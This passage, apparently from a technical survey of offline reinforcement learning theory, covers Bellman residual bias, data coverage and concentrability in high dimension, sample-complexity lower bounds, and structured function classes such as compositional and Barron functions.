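The squared Bellman residual is hard to estimate because a log usually contains only one next state for each state and action. The obvious loss is the average of $(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'))^2$. Its expected value is the squared residual plus the variance of the target. If the reward is fixed, that variance is γ² times the variance of the next state's value. Minimizing the loss therefore favours functions that assign similar values to all next states, even if those functions are wrong. Fitted Q-iteration holds the target fixed during each regression, so the target's variance does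 not affect which function minimizes the loss. Removing the bias directly would require two independent next states from the same state and action, which is why this is called the double-sampling problem.

*Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (Kang and Jang, 2025) analyses a method that trains a second function ζ(s, a) to predict the next state's value, uses it to estimate the variance, and subtracts that estimate from the loss. The method replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth version. Stochastic gradient training, with descent in Q and ascent in ζ, then reaches an excess squared residual of order 1/n, and the exponent does not depend on the dimension.

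This rate bounds the error relative to the best network in a class of fixed size. The total error also includes the error of approximating $Q^*$, which depends on the dimension. The proof assumes that gradients vanish only at optimal parameters (the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition is the quantitative form of this assumption), and that ζ can represent the expected next value for every candidate Q. Since the Bellman update is the reward plus γ times that expected value, the second assumption is close to assuming completeness.

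### Learning the Bellman operator with diffusion models

Chen and colleagues avoid the double-sampling problem by generating the missing next states. Their method needs three independent batches of logged transitions:

1. Train a model of the reward on the first batch and a model of the next state on the second. Both are conditional diffusion models. Training adds Gaussian noise to the observed outcomes and teaches a ReLU network to estimate the gradient of the log density of the noisy data, given s and a. Running the process backwards turns pure noise into new samples.
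2. For each state and action in the third batch, draw m rewards and m next states from the models. For any candidate Q, the average of the m sampled targets estimates the Bellman update.
3. Choose the ReLU network with the smallest average squared difference between its values and its estimated updates.

The variance that caused the bias shrinks as m grows, and m of order n is enough. A network within b of $Q^*$ everywhere has a residual of at most (1+γ)b, so the approximation error in the proof depends only on the distance from $Q^*$ to the class, not on the updates of other networks.

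Here $d_x$ and $d_a$ are the dimensions of the state and action. With enough data for the two models, the root-mean-square error in $Q^*$ is of order $n^{-\alpha/(d_x+d_a+2\alpha)}$ up to logarithms, where $n$ is the size of the third batch. Splitting $\tilde n$ transitions among the three batches gives $\tilde n^{-\alpha/(2d_x+d_a+2\alpha)}$. The lower bound given earlier with Stone's rate is $\tilde n^{-\alpha/(d_x+d_a+2\alpha)}$ in this notation. The table gives the requirements for ten state variables, two action variables, $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

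| Batch | What the method learns | Variables | Transitions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Density of the reward given s and a | 13 | 10^8.5 |
| 2 | Density of the next state given s and a | 22 | 10¹³ |
| 3 | $Q^*$ | 12 | 10⁸ |

The whole method therefore needs $\varepsilon^{-13}$ transitions, while the lower bound is $\varepsilon^{-8}$. Nearly all of the data are used to fit the model of the next state. The omitted logarithmic factors are about 10¹⁴ at n = 10¹³, so the table shows only how the requirements grow.

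The state dimension counts twice because the transition density is a function of both the old state and the new one, so a grid for it needs a cell for every combination of the two. An accurate density estimate gives the expected value of every bounded function of the next state. A Bellman update needs the expected value of only one such function, and that value depends only on the 12 coordinates of s and a. The lower bound comes from small bumps spread over the same 12-dimensional space.

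Chen and colleagues compare their rate with earlier ones, but they use only the rate for the third batch. For the numbers above, an earlier result they quote for deep policy iteration, which assumes completeness, corresponds to $\varepsilon^{-10}$. This exponent is between the 8 of the final fit and the 13 of the whole method. In general, the whole method has a smaller exponent than the earlier method only when $d_x < 2\alpha$.

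### What takes the place of completeness

The theorem does not assume completeness by name, but its conditions on the dynamics are strong. The transition density must be α-smooth in all 22 variables. It must also be bounded above and below by positive constants, so every state can follow every other in one step. For a walking robot, this would mean some chance of going from lying on the floor to striding upright within a fraction of a second. The theorem also requires extra smoothness near the edges of the state space and, for α = 2, bounded derivatives up to order 16 in the current state and action.

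These conditions imply the smooth version of completeness, by the integral argument above, so fitted Q-iteration would work on the same problems. With fresh batches and a number of rounds that grows like log n, it should need about $\varepsilon^{-8}$ samples in the example, matching the exponent of the lower bound, apart from logarithms and factors of the horizon. It could need even fewer, because 16 derivatives in the current state and action make each update a much smoother target than α = 2 suggests. The classical rate with α = 16 and d = 12 is $\varepsilon^{-2.75}$. This is consistent with the lower bound, which covers a larger set of problems, without the conditions on extra derivatives. The exponent 13 thus comes from learning the full density and is not a property of these problems.

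Coverage is the other hard condition. With continuous actions, a policy that always picks the single best action puts all its probability on one point, and a dataset with a spread of actions can't cover that point often enough. Chen and colleagues instead compare with policies that choose at random among all actions whose value is within δ of the best, and they let δ shrink as n grows. They also assume that the concentrability of these policies stays bounded. But if Q has one rounded peak over the actions, the set of near-best actions shrinks with δ and the concentrability grows, like 1/δ for two action variables. Rebalancing the terms of their bound to account for this raises the sample requirement from $\varepsilon^{-13}$ to about $\varepsilon^{-19.5}$.

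The proof further assumes that all transitions are independent and that the learner finds exact maxima over actions and exact minimisers over networks.

### Experiments on two simulators and a hospital database

Chen and colleagues compared the method with fitted Q-iteration using deep networks, MABO, and MOPO. MABO minimises a Bellman error with the help of a second function class, and MOPO trains a policy in a learned model and penalises uncertain predictions. The first two tasks are Pendulum, in which a motor swings up a rod and balances it, and Swimmer, in which a chain of links moves through a fluid. The logs came from 200 episodes of random actions. The new method used 20,000 transitions for the diffusion models and another 20,000 for the final fit.

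The third task uses intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III database. Each transition covers four hours of a sepsis patient's treatment, and the nine actions combine three dose levels of fluids with three of blood-pressure drugs. The training set has about 85,000 transitions from 5,000 patients. The reward is the negative of the next SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, and γ = 0.7, giving an effective horizon of just over three steps. Higher numbers are better in all three tasks.

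| Task | Diffusion models | Fitted Q-iteration | MABO | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −177.06 | −212.92 | −206.39 | −232.40 |
| Swimmer | 71.90 | 30.93 | 39.33 | 34.98 |
| Sepsis treatment | −5.33 | −6.69 | −5.92 | −5.88 |

In the sepsis task, the doctors' decisions scored −5.59 and random treatment scored −8.27. Only the new method scored above the doctors. These scores come from a simulator trained on patient records, and an error in the simulator could account for a difference of 0.26 points. Each simulator result is an average of three training runs.

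The experiments do little to test the theorem's rates. Pendulum and Swimmer have deterministic dynamics, so they lack the transition densities the theorem requires. The inputs also have few dimensions. Chen and colleagues compressed the 41 clinical variables to 11 before training, using principal component analysis for all but the SOFA score, and the two simulators have even fewer inputs. None of the tasks varies the state dimension, which a test of the doubled exponent would require.

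## Data coverage in high dimension and lower bounds

The error bounds for fitted Q-iteration multiply the regression error by √κ, and most of the worked examples use κ = 1. In high dimension κ can be extremely large, because small differences between two policies in each coordinate multiply across coordinates. Even when κ is small, some problems require a very large logged dataset with any method.

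### Three ways to measure coverage

Let μ be the distribution of states and actions in the log, and ν their distribution at a given step under a policy. The concentrability κ is the largest value of ν/μ over all policies, steps, states and actions. A log with a small κ must contain every situation that any policy could reach, including those that a good policy avoids. For the Walker, this includes every way of falling over.

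The one-policy ratio takes the same maximum for a single policy, usually the optimal one, so the log only needs to cover what that policy does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a result by Rashidinejad and co-authors that about $SH^2C/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough for problems with a finite number S of states and a ratio of C. If C is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better policy than the one that produced the log. Methods that rely on this weaker condition have to avoid poorly covered actions, usually through pessimism.

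Some ratio of this kind is unavoidable. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple argument. Suppose one state has a reward of either +1 or −1 and all others have a reward of zero. If the policy reaches that state in one episode out of ten, but the state makes up only a millionth of the logged data, the learner needs about a million transitions to see it once.

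The third measure takes account of the functions involved. Error propagation uses κ only to convert an average error on the log into an average error along the policy's path. For a class $\mathcal Q$ that contains the possible errors, this step needs only the quantity

$$1+\chi^2_{\mathcal Q}=\sup_{f\in\mathcal Q}\frac{(\mathbb E_{\nu}f)^2}{\mathbb E_{\mu}f^2}.$$

*Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep Networks* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses this restricted χ² divergence in an error bound for fitted Q-evaluation. If $\mathcal Q$ contains every function, the supremum is attained at f = ν/μ, and the formula gives the ordinary value 1 + χ², which is the average of the density ratio over the policy's own visits. A smaller $\mathcal Q$ can only lower the supremum, so the restricted value is at most the ordinary one. The ordinary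 value is in turn at most the maximum density ratio, because it is an average of that ratio.

### How the ratio grows with dimension

Suppose the logged transitions are spread evenly over the d-dimensional unit cube, and the target policy visits only one half of each coordinate's range. That region has volume $2^{-d}$, so the density ratio is $2^d$. At d = 24, only about one transition in 17 million falls in the region, so a log of 100,000 transitions most likely contains none.

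In another example, both distributions are Gaussian with variance 1 in every coordinate, and their means differ by 0.5 in each. The density ratio is unbounded because the policy's density can exceed the log's by any factor far out in the tails. The average ratio is finite, and the formula quoted by Ji and colleagues, $1+\chi^2=e^{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2}$, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means, gives $e^{0.25d}$.

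| Input | d | Density ratio, half of every range | 1 + χ², means 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small control problem | 4 | 16 | 2.7 |
| Walker, state only | 24 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 403 |
| Walker, state and action | 30 | 10⁹ | 1,800 |
| A larger robot | 100 | 10³⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Walker as one 64×64 colour image | 12,288 | 10³⁶⁹⁹ | 10¹³³⁴ |

In both examples the coordinates vary independently, so the factors for single coordinates (2 and about 1.28) multiply. The last row would apply only if every pixel varied independently. The Walker's posture determines every pixel in its image, so the ratio for images is at most the ratio for postures.

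These factors can increase an error bound much more than they increase the difficulty of the problem. Lee and colleagues' bound contains $\kappa^{1+d/(2\alpha)}$, which for $\kappa=2^{24}$ and α = 2 is $\kappa^7$, or about 10⁵⁰. Yet in the first example the log is equally dense everywhere, so a method that averages neighbouring observations is about as accurate inside the policy's region as outside it. The bound is larger because it allows for a network whose whole error lies inside that region. Least squares does little to prevent this, since the region contributes almost nothing to the average error on the log.

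### What a bounded ratio rules out

Statisticians met the same problem when they compared treated and untreated patients. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines the usual assumption that every patient's probability of treatment, given all recorded characteristics, lies between η and 1 − η. If the groups are equal in size and η = 0.1, the density ratio between them lies between 1/9 and 9.

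Their argument carries over to a log and a policy. For any function g, the averages under the two distributions differ by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of g on the log, and χ² is at most κ − 1. Now take g to be the weighted sum of the coordinates that points in the direction in which the means differ. If the coordinates are uncorrelated on the log and have variance 1, their means differ by at most

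$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa-1}{d}}$$

on average. With κ = 9 this is 0.58 standard deviations at d = 24, 0.28 at d = 100 and 0.026 at d = 12,288. A small κ therefore allows a large difference in one coordinate, or a tiny one in each, but not a moderate difference in all of them.

D'Amour and colleagues also show that under their assumption no classifier can tell which group a person belongs to with accuracy above 1 − η, however many characteristics it uses. This suggests checking coverage in offline learning by training a classifier to distinguish logged states from states that the new policy visits. If the classifier is right more than 90% of the time, the ratio of the two state densities cannot lie between 1/9 and 9 everywhere.

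Analysts often handle poor overlap by discarding the cases that lack it, but in high dimension few may remain. If the best classifier predicts the treatment with 99% accuracy, at most 10% of the cases have a treatment probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Discarding cases also changes the quantity being estimated, because the remaining cases represent only part of the population.

Two kinds of structure keep overlap possible in high dimension. If the distributions differ only through a few coordinates or a hidden variable, overlap in those is enough. If the coordinates are strongly correlated, the limit on the difference in means does not tighten as d grows.

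*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that recording more covariates usually makes it more plausible that nothing relevant is missing, but also makes the treatment more predictable and overlap less plausible. Similarly, in offline learning, adding sensors or past frames brings the state closer to the Markov property, but κ stays the same or grows, because the ratio for a subset of the coordinates is an average of the ratios for the full set.

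### When a restricted divergence stays small

Restricting the class of functions can remove the exponential growth. Let $\mathcal Q$ contain only linear functions of the coordinates plus a constant. In the Gaussian example the restricted value is 1 + 0.25d, or 7 at d = 24 and 26 at d = 100, compared with 403 and 7 × 10¹⁰ without the restriction. In the half-range example it is 1 + 0.75d, or 19 at d = 24 instead of 17 million. A linear function cannot be large in one corner of the cube and zero everywhere else, so a small error on the logged data limits the error in the corner.

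Smooth functions can make the ratio grow exponentially with d. A bound on the derivatives does not limit the ratio, because multiplying f by a small constant shrinks its derivatives and leaves the ratio unchanged. For example, the product of d hat-shaped functions, one on the policy's half of each coordinate's range, gives a ratio of $1.5^d$, which is almost 17,000 at d = 24.

Smooth functions can approximate ν/μ as closely as desired on average, so the supremum over smooth functions equals the ordinary 1 + χ². Ji and colleagues' theorem takes $\mathcal Q$ to be the sums of networks and Besov functions, which include these smooth functions. They say that the restricted divergence is often much smaller than the density ratio, and this is still true here, since 403 is finite and the density ratio is unbounded. But the reduction comes from averaging the ratio, not from the smoothness of the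 class, and $e^{0.25d}$ still grows exponentially in $d$.

One way to make smoothness count is to ignore functions smaller than the regression error, since errors of that size do little harm.

### The price of continuous actions

*Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir, 2026) applies this idea to a problem that directly affects the Walker. When the logged actions have a continuous distribution, the density ratio of a deterministic policy is infinite. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues assume a finite κ for continuous actions, but Haußmann and colleagues point out that no data distribution can provide it.

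Their remedy is to average the policy's action over a window of radius σ. With $d_a$ action variables, the density ratio falls to order $\sigma^{-d_a}$. In exchange, the analysis has to add the amount by which the Bellman error can change within the window, which is at most of order $\sigma^\beta$ if the error has smoothness β in the action. For a function class so simple that the regression error falls like $N^{-1/2}$, the total is about

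$$\sigma^{-d_a/2}N^{-1/2}+\sigma^{\beta}.$$

The two terms are equal at $\sigma=N^{-1/(d_a+2\beta)}$, which gives a loss of order $N^{-\beta/(d_a+2\beta)}$. For the Walker, which has six action variables, a loss of 0.1 corresponds to 10⁸ transitions when β = 1 and 10⁵ when β = 2.

This result holds only if transitions are random and have bounded densities. If the dynamics are deterministic, as in the simulated Walker, the analysis must also smooth the state, and the loss falls only as $N^{-1/(d_s+d_a+2)}$, where $d_s$ is the number of state variables. With 24 state variables and six action variables, the loss falls as $N^{-1/32}$, so reaching a loss of 0.1 takes $10^{32}$ transitions.

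Haußmann and colleagues prove lower bounds with the same exponents for deterministic dynamics, provided the learner's states come from bounded densities. The proof uses a construction from bandit problems, in which the learner chooses among actions and there is no changing state. Roughly, the reward is flat except for a bump of width $\sigma$ and height $\sigma^\beta$ around the best action. Only a share $\sigma^{d_a}$ of the logged actions fall on the bump, and detecting it through the noise takes about $\sigma^{-2\beta}$ of those, so the learner needs about $\sigma^{-(d_a+2\beta)}$ logged actions in total. The function class can be tiny because only the bump's position has to be described, so this exponential growth in $d_a$ comes from coverage alone.

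### A one-step problem is a regression

If each episode ends after one action, the Q-function is the expected reward r(s, a), and the dataset consists of state-action pairs with noisy rewards. Estimating the Q-function is then ordinary regression, so Stone's minimax rate is a lower bound for every offline method. The bound also holds for longer horizons, because they include problems where the next state has the same distribution regardless of the current state and action. In those problems $Q^*$ is r plus a constant, so estimating it still means estimating r.

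The rate comes from a construction with small bumps, like those in Yarotsky's lower bound on network size and Chen and colleagues' lower bound for $Q^*$. The input cube is divided into $M^d$ cells, each with a bump of height $M^{-\alpha}$ that points up or down at random. Each cell contains about $n/M^d$ observations, and finding the direction of its bump takes about $M^{2\alpha}$. With fewer than $M^{d+2\alpha}$ total observations, the estimate gets the direction wrong in a constant share of the cells. Setting $\varepsilon=M^{-\alpha}$ gives $n\approx\varepsilon^{-2-d/\alpha}$.

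The same construction also limits how well a learned policy can perform. Suppose a second action always gives the reward that the first would give without the bumps. A learner that cannot tell whether each bump is positive or negative picks the worse action in a constant fraction of the cells, so its average reward is about ε below optimal.

Lee and colleagues use an information-based argument to derive a lower bound for offline Q-learning. They show that N transitions with noise variance σ² cannot be used to estimate D free parameters with squared error below order σ²D/N, and then balance this bound against the approximation error.

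Better coverage would not lower these sample sizes, because the log in this construction already covers the cube evenly.

### Linear value functions with a long horizon

Very smooth functions can also be hard to learn offline. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes that the Q-function of every policy is linear in D known features and that the log covers all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. Under these assumptions, least squares needs a number of samples proportional to D when there is one step, but with H steps every method needs at least about $(D/2)^H$ samples to estimate the value of a policy to within a constant error.

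The hard instance has two actions and, at each of the H steps, D/2 ordinary states and one special state. Each ordinary state has its own feature for the first action and another for the second. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the D/2 first-action features, divided by $\sqrt{D/2}$ to give it length 1.

1. In every ordinary state, the first action leads to the special state of the next step. The special state always leads to the next special state.
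2. Since values are linear in the features, a special state is worth $\sqrt{D/2}$ times as much as an ordinary state at the same step. Over H steps, these factors multiply to $(D/2)^{H/2}$.
3. The log contains only ordinary states. Their reward is zero until the last step, where it is +1 or −1 with a tiny average $r_0$.
4. If $r_0$ is zero, the first special state is worth 0. If $r_0=(D/2)^{-H/2}$, it is worth 1. Telling these two cases apart takes about $(D/2)^H$ observations of the last reward.

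With 20 features and ten steps, this is 10¹⁰ samples. The bound grows exponentially in the horizon H, but for any fixed H it is polynomial in the number of features D. The instance has only about DH states, so a large state space is not the cause.

In this example the density ratio is infinite because the logged data never include the special states. But the restricted divergence for linear functions is small, with $1+\chi^2_{\mathcal Q}$ at most D at every step. A small restricted divergence therefore does not guarantee an accurate estimate unless the regression errors stay in the class. Here they do not, because the Bellman update of a slightly wrong linear function is not linear. If the class is Bellman complete, a polynomial number of samples is enough.

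### One set of weights for all steps

In Wang and colleagues' setting, each step has its own weights, so the number of weights grows with the horizon H. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett, 2021) studies the discounted case, where every step shares the same D weights. It shows that whenever $D\gamma^2>1$, some problems need a number of samples exponential in $D\gamma^2$, again with linear Q-functions and the best possible coverage of the features.

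The lower-bound construction arranges the states in levels and gives each level its own m features, so D features provide D/m levels. The value grows by a factor of √m γ per level, while the logged data contain nonzero rewards only at the bottom level. With γ = 0.99 and m = 3, the required number of samples contains a factor of about $2.94^{D/3}$, which is more than two billion at D = 60 and about 10⁴⁷ at D = 300.

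Slightly poorer coverage can make the problem impossible. The smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix, which measures how well the log covers the worst-covered direction, is at most $1/D$. If it is $\gamma^2/D$, which is 98% of the maximum at $\gamma = 0.99$, even an infinite log may not be enough. In the example that shows this, the log contains only states that lead into the levels. Their feature vectors cover every direction but are shorter by a factor of $\gamma$. The reward is zero in all of these states, so the log contains no information about the rewards at the bottom.

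### Good coverage and a class of two functions

In both linear examples, the logged data omit states that the policy visits. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) show in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that full coverage does not solve the problem. In their construction, κ is at most 16 for all policies, and the function class contains only two functions, one of which is the exact Q-function of every policy. Learning a good policy still requires on the order of $S^{1/3}$ samples, where S is the number of states and can be arbitrarily large.

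The learner makes only one decision that matters. Action 1 leads to a state with a known reward of 3/8. Action 2 leads to one of many intermediate states, chosen at random from a hidden subset. States in the hidden subset then lead to X, which pays 1, or to Y, which pays 0. All the other intermediate states lead to Z or Y, and no policy ever reaches them. The hidden subset takes one of two forms:

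| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the subset | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a state in the subset | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from any other intermediate state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Better first action | 1 | 2 |

The log covers all intermediate states evenly, including those that no policy reaches, but never includes the reward in Z. In both worlds, 1/8 of its transitions from intermediate states go to X, 3/8 to Z and 1/2 to Y. The logs differ only in patterns across repeated visits to the same state, such as how often a state goes to X twice, and in a log much smaller than √S almost no state appears twice. Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage, because a log restricted to the reachable states would immediately distinguish the two worlds.

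This blow-up depends only on the number of states $S$ and occurs even with three steps and two features. The dimension of the state space matters if the states are cells of a grid. With ten cells per coordinate, 24 dimensions give 10²⁴ states, so $S^{1/3}$ is 10⁸.

$Q^*$ is constant, and therefore smooth, over the whole set of intermediate states. But applying World 2's Bellman operator to World 1's Q-function gives a function that is not smooth, because it is three times as high inside the hidden subset as outside it. Bellman completeness would require the function class to contain such a function for every possible subset. Smooth transition densities also exclude arbitrarily fine subsets, so assuming that every Bellman update is smooth is much stronger than assuming that $Q^*$ is smooth.

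Foster and colleagues note that the construction needs random transitions. When the dynamics are deterministic, minimising the Bellman residual has no double-sampling bias, so realizability and a finite κ suffice.

### Whole trajectories instead of single transitions

Foster and colleagues' log consists of separate transitions, and they asked whether complete trajectories would help. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, proved that they do if the Q-function of every policy is linear in D features. About $\kappa^4H^7D^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories are then enough. With κ = 16, H = 10, D = 2 and ε = 0.1 this is about 10¹⁵, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the result matters mainly because the bound does not depend on the number of states S.

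The proof skips states in which the choice of action hardly matters. Without those states, the problem is close to a linear Markov decision process, which is Bellman complete. Skipping a state means adding up the rewards until the next state that isn't skipped, so the data must contain whole trajectories. Tkachuk and colleagues leave open whether the method can run in reasonable time.

Jia and colleagues prove that trajectories do not help when the class contains only the Q-function of the policy under evaluation. In their examples, the density ratio for that policy grows no faster than H³, but the number of trajectories required is exponential in H. Hardly any state appears twice in the log, so the learner has to treat states as one if every function in the class assigns them the same value. After this merging, the policy may visit some groups of states exponentially more often than they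 appear in the log.

### Covering only the best policy

Bellman completeness gives fitted Q-iteration its guarantees when κ is small for all policies. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, show that it is not sufficient when the log covers only the optimal policy. Their class has four functions, is Bellman complete and contains $Q^*$, and the one-policy ratio is at most 2. A loss of ε still requires at least on the order of

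$$\frac1\varepsilon\min\Big(\sqrt S,\ \frac1{\Delta^2}\Big)$$

transitions, where Δ is the smallest gap in value between the best action and the next best.

The learner must first choose between two actions whose average rewards are ½ and ½ + Δ. The better action leads, through one of many intermediate states, to a final state where the logged action is best. The other leads to a final state where the best action is one of two that never appear in the log, so the learner can only guess between them. To avoid this, it must identify the better first action. Comparing the rewards takes about 1/Δ² samples, or 10,000 at Δ = 0.01. Tracing the path through the intermediate states requires the same state to appear in two separate transitions, which takes a log of about √S transitions, where S is the number of states.

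In this example, the learner can narrow $Q^*$ down to a few candidates and still not know which policy is safe. Liu and colleagues therefore treat choosing a policy as a separate problem from estimating $Q^*$. They show that choosing a policy becomes manageable if Δ is large or if the objective penalises departures from a reference policy.

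## Value functions made of simple parts

The lower bounds for regression come from functions that can rise or fall independently in every cell of a high-dimensional grid. Few value functions in practice are likely to be that irregular. The Walker's reward, for example, depends only on the torso's tilt, height and forward speed. If a Q-function also breaks down into parts with few inputs each, the exponent in the sample size can depend on the number of inputs per part instead of on d.

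### Functions built in stages

Fan and colleagues state their theorem on fitted Q-iteration for functions of the form $f=g_q\circ\cdots\circ g_1$, a class that Schmidt-Hieber had studied in ordinary regression. Stage $g_1$ turns the $d$ inputs into a list of intermediate numbers, $g_2$ turns those into another list, and so on until $g_q$ outputs a single number. Stage $g_j$ may produce many numbers, but each is a function of at most $t_j$ of the stage's inputs, with smoothness $\alpha_j$.

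The root-mean-square regression error is then, up to logarithms,

$$\max_j\, n^{-\alpha_j^*/(2\alpha_j^*+t_j)},\qquad \alpha_j^*=\alpha_j\prod_{l>j}\min(\alpha_l,1),$$

so an error of ε takes about $\varepsilon^{-2-\max_j t_j/\alpha_j^*}$ samples. The worst ratio among the stages replaces d/α. (Fan and colleagues describe this as the fastest of the stages' rates, but their formula takes the largest error, so the slowest stage decides.)

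The corrected smoothness $\alpha_j^*$ accounts for how later stages change an error from stage $j$. A later stage with a bounded slope multiplies an error δ by at most a constant. A later stage with smoothness ½, such as a square root near zero, can turn δ into √δ, which halves the corrected smoothness of the stages before it.

The table takes 24 inputs, α = 2 and ε = 0.1 and ignores constants.

| Function | t | Samples |
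|---|---|---|
| Sum of functions of one input each | 1 | 316 |
| Sum of functions of two inputs each | 2 | 1,000 |
| Sum of functions of six inputs each | 6 | 100,000 |
| General function | 24 | 10¹⁴ |

The first row is an additive function. Its final sum depends on 24 intermediate numbers, but a sum has derivatives of every order, so its ratio of t to smoothness is negligible. The figure of 316 samples is somewhat optimistic because each of the 24 component functions has its own error. If the squared errors add up, $n^{-4/5}$ has to fall to 0.01/24, which takes about 17,000 samples, still well below the 100,000 transitions in the Walker logs.

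### How a network follows the stages

Fan and colleagues' proof builds one small network for each component of each stage. A component with t inputs needs only N grid cells to reach an error of order $N^{-\alpha/t}$. The networks within a stage run in parallel, and their outputs feed the networks of the next stage. The theorem uses sparse networks because most of the weights between the small networks are zero.

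The number of weights per component also contains the factor $(t+\alpha+1)^{3+t}$. At α = 2 this is 256 for t = 1, about 390 million for t = 6 and about 4 × 10³⁸ for t = 24. The theorem applies only once n is large enough that a power of log n exceeds this factor, so even moderate values of t require a very large n.

A fixed-grid method cannot use the stages in this way. If the target is a wavy function of the sum of all 24 inputs, a ReLU network can compute the sum in its first layer and then only has to approximate a function of one variable. On a grid over the original coordinates, the function varies along every axis and looks like a general function of 24 variables. Schmidt-Hieber proved that wavelet methods, which use such grids, converge more slowly than networks on such functions.

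### Which environments keep the structure

For Q-functions, Fan and colleagues obtain the rate above, multiplied by the factors for actions, horizon and coverage. The horizon factor contains the same ratio, so it improves too. It is $H^5$ for an additive function with α = 2, compared with $H^{28}$ for a general function of the Walker's state. The theorem treats each action separately, which matters because if Q were additive in states and actions together, the best action would be the same in every state.

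This result requires an assumption about the dynamics. The Bellman update of every network in the class, including networks that fit noise, must have the same staged structure, and it is not enough for $Q^*$ alone to have it.

This is extremely restrictive for additive functions. Large networks can approximate any function v of the next state, so the average of v under $P(s'\mid s,a)$ would have to be additive in s for every v. That is possible only if the transition density is itself a sum of terms that each depend on one coordinate of s. The next state would then depend on a single, randomly chosen coordinate of the current state and not on the other 23, which is not true of any walking robot.

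Fan and colleagues give a more useful sufficient condition. Suppose the transition density depends on the current state and action only through a few features $h_2(s,a)$. Then

$$(T^*f)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,h_4\big(h_2(s,a)\big),$$

where $h_4$ depends on the network f but has only as many inputs as there are features. If 21 of 24 state variables were sensor noise, drawn afresh at every step, three features would be enough and 10^3.5, or about 3,000, samples would replace 10¹⁴. The Walker's next posture depends on all its joints, so the condition brings no gain there.

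Local interactions do not help much either. Suppose 24 variables are in a row and each is influenced only by itself and its two neighbours. Even if the networks are restricted to additive functions and there are no actions to choose, one Bellman update produces sums of functions of three variables, the next produces sums of functions of five, and after 12 updates some terms involve every variable. Structure in the reward is therefore gradually lost over a long horizon unless the dynamics preserve it.

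Fan and colleagues point out that their condition can also hold for deterministic dynamics. The maximum of a network over the actions is Lipschitz in the state, so the update is a composition of allowed functions. But this maximum depends on the whole next state, so t = 24, and its Lipschitz smoothness gives α = 1. The sample size is then $\varepsilon^{-26}$, which is larger than for a general function with α = 2. The theorem also treats the slope of each stage as a fixed constant, while the slopes of the networks can grow with their size.

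### Mixed smoothness

A function can also be easy to learn without splitting into separate parts. Ordinary smoothness α = 2 bounds derivatives of total order two. Mixed smoothness α = 2 bounds every derivative taken at most twice in each coordinate. With 24 coordinates, these include one of total order 48. Suzuki proved that ReLU networks learn functions of mixed smoothness α with a squared error of order $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$, the rate for a single variable, times a power of log n. The dimension d affects this rate only through the exponent of log n, which grows in proportion to d.

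The logarithmic factor is large. For d = 24 and α = 2, the exponent of log n is at least 18, and $(\log n)^{18}$ is over 10²⁰ at n = 10⁶.

Suppose we cut the cube into boxes by halving each coordinate i a total of $j_i$ times. If the function has mixed smoothness, the detail that appears only at that resolution shrinks like $2^{-\alpha(j_1+\cdots+j_d)}$, so a network can skip boxes with a large total number of cuts. If the details are uncorrelated and have at most this size, keeping every combination of up to six cuts in total leaves an error of 0.1. This takes about 34 million boxes and about three billion samples, compared with 10¹² boxes and 10¹⁴ samples for a general function.

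If the reward and the transition density have mixed smoothness, Bellman updates do too, by the same integral argument as for ordinary smoothness. But the bound on the derivatives can be enormous. It is about 2 × 10⁴⁷ for the derivative of order 48 if each of 24 coordinates has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1.

### Barron functions

Networks with one hidden layer have a class of their own, named after the statistician Andrew Barron. A Barron function is an average, possibly over infinitely many neurons, of the form

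$$f(x)=\int b(w)\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\,d\rho(w),$$

where w ranges over directions of length 1 and ρ is a probability distribution. The Barron norm ‖f‖ is the smallest possible value of $\int|b(w)|\,d\rho(w)$.

Sampling shows why d does not appear in the approximation error. We can draw m neurons at random, with probabilities proportional to |b|, and average them with the right signs. For inputs of length 1, each neuron's output is at most ‖f‖ in size, so the average has variance at most ‖f‖²/m around f(x). Some choice of m neurons therefore has root-mean-square error at most ‖f‖/√m. With ‖f‖ = 1 and ε = 0.1, 100 neurons are enough, whether d is 24 or 12,288.

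The Barron norm can depend on the dimension, even when the formula for the number of neurons does not include it explicitly. By the earlier count, a general function of 24 variables with α = 2 needs about 10¹² weights for an error of 0.1, or 4 × 10¹⁰ neurons with 25 weights each. If m = (‖f‖/ε)² neurons are always enough, some of these functions must have a Barron norm of at least 20,000. The norm grows as one resolves finer detail, and most functions with only two derivatives in 24 dimensions have no finite Barron norm.

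### Fitted Q-iteration in Barron and kernel classes

Long, Han and E (2021), in *An $L^2$ Analysis of Reinforcement Learning in High Dimensions*, carried this over to fitted Q-iteration with a finite set of actions. They assume that the reward has a bounded Barron norm as a function of the state, and that the transition density, measured relative to some reference distribution, has a norm of at most $B_p$ for every next state. By the same integral argument, every Bellman update then has a bounded norm as well. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and adds a penalty on the size of the weights to each regression, which lets it use networks of any width m. With n samples for each of H steps, the policy's loss is of order

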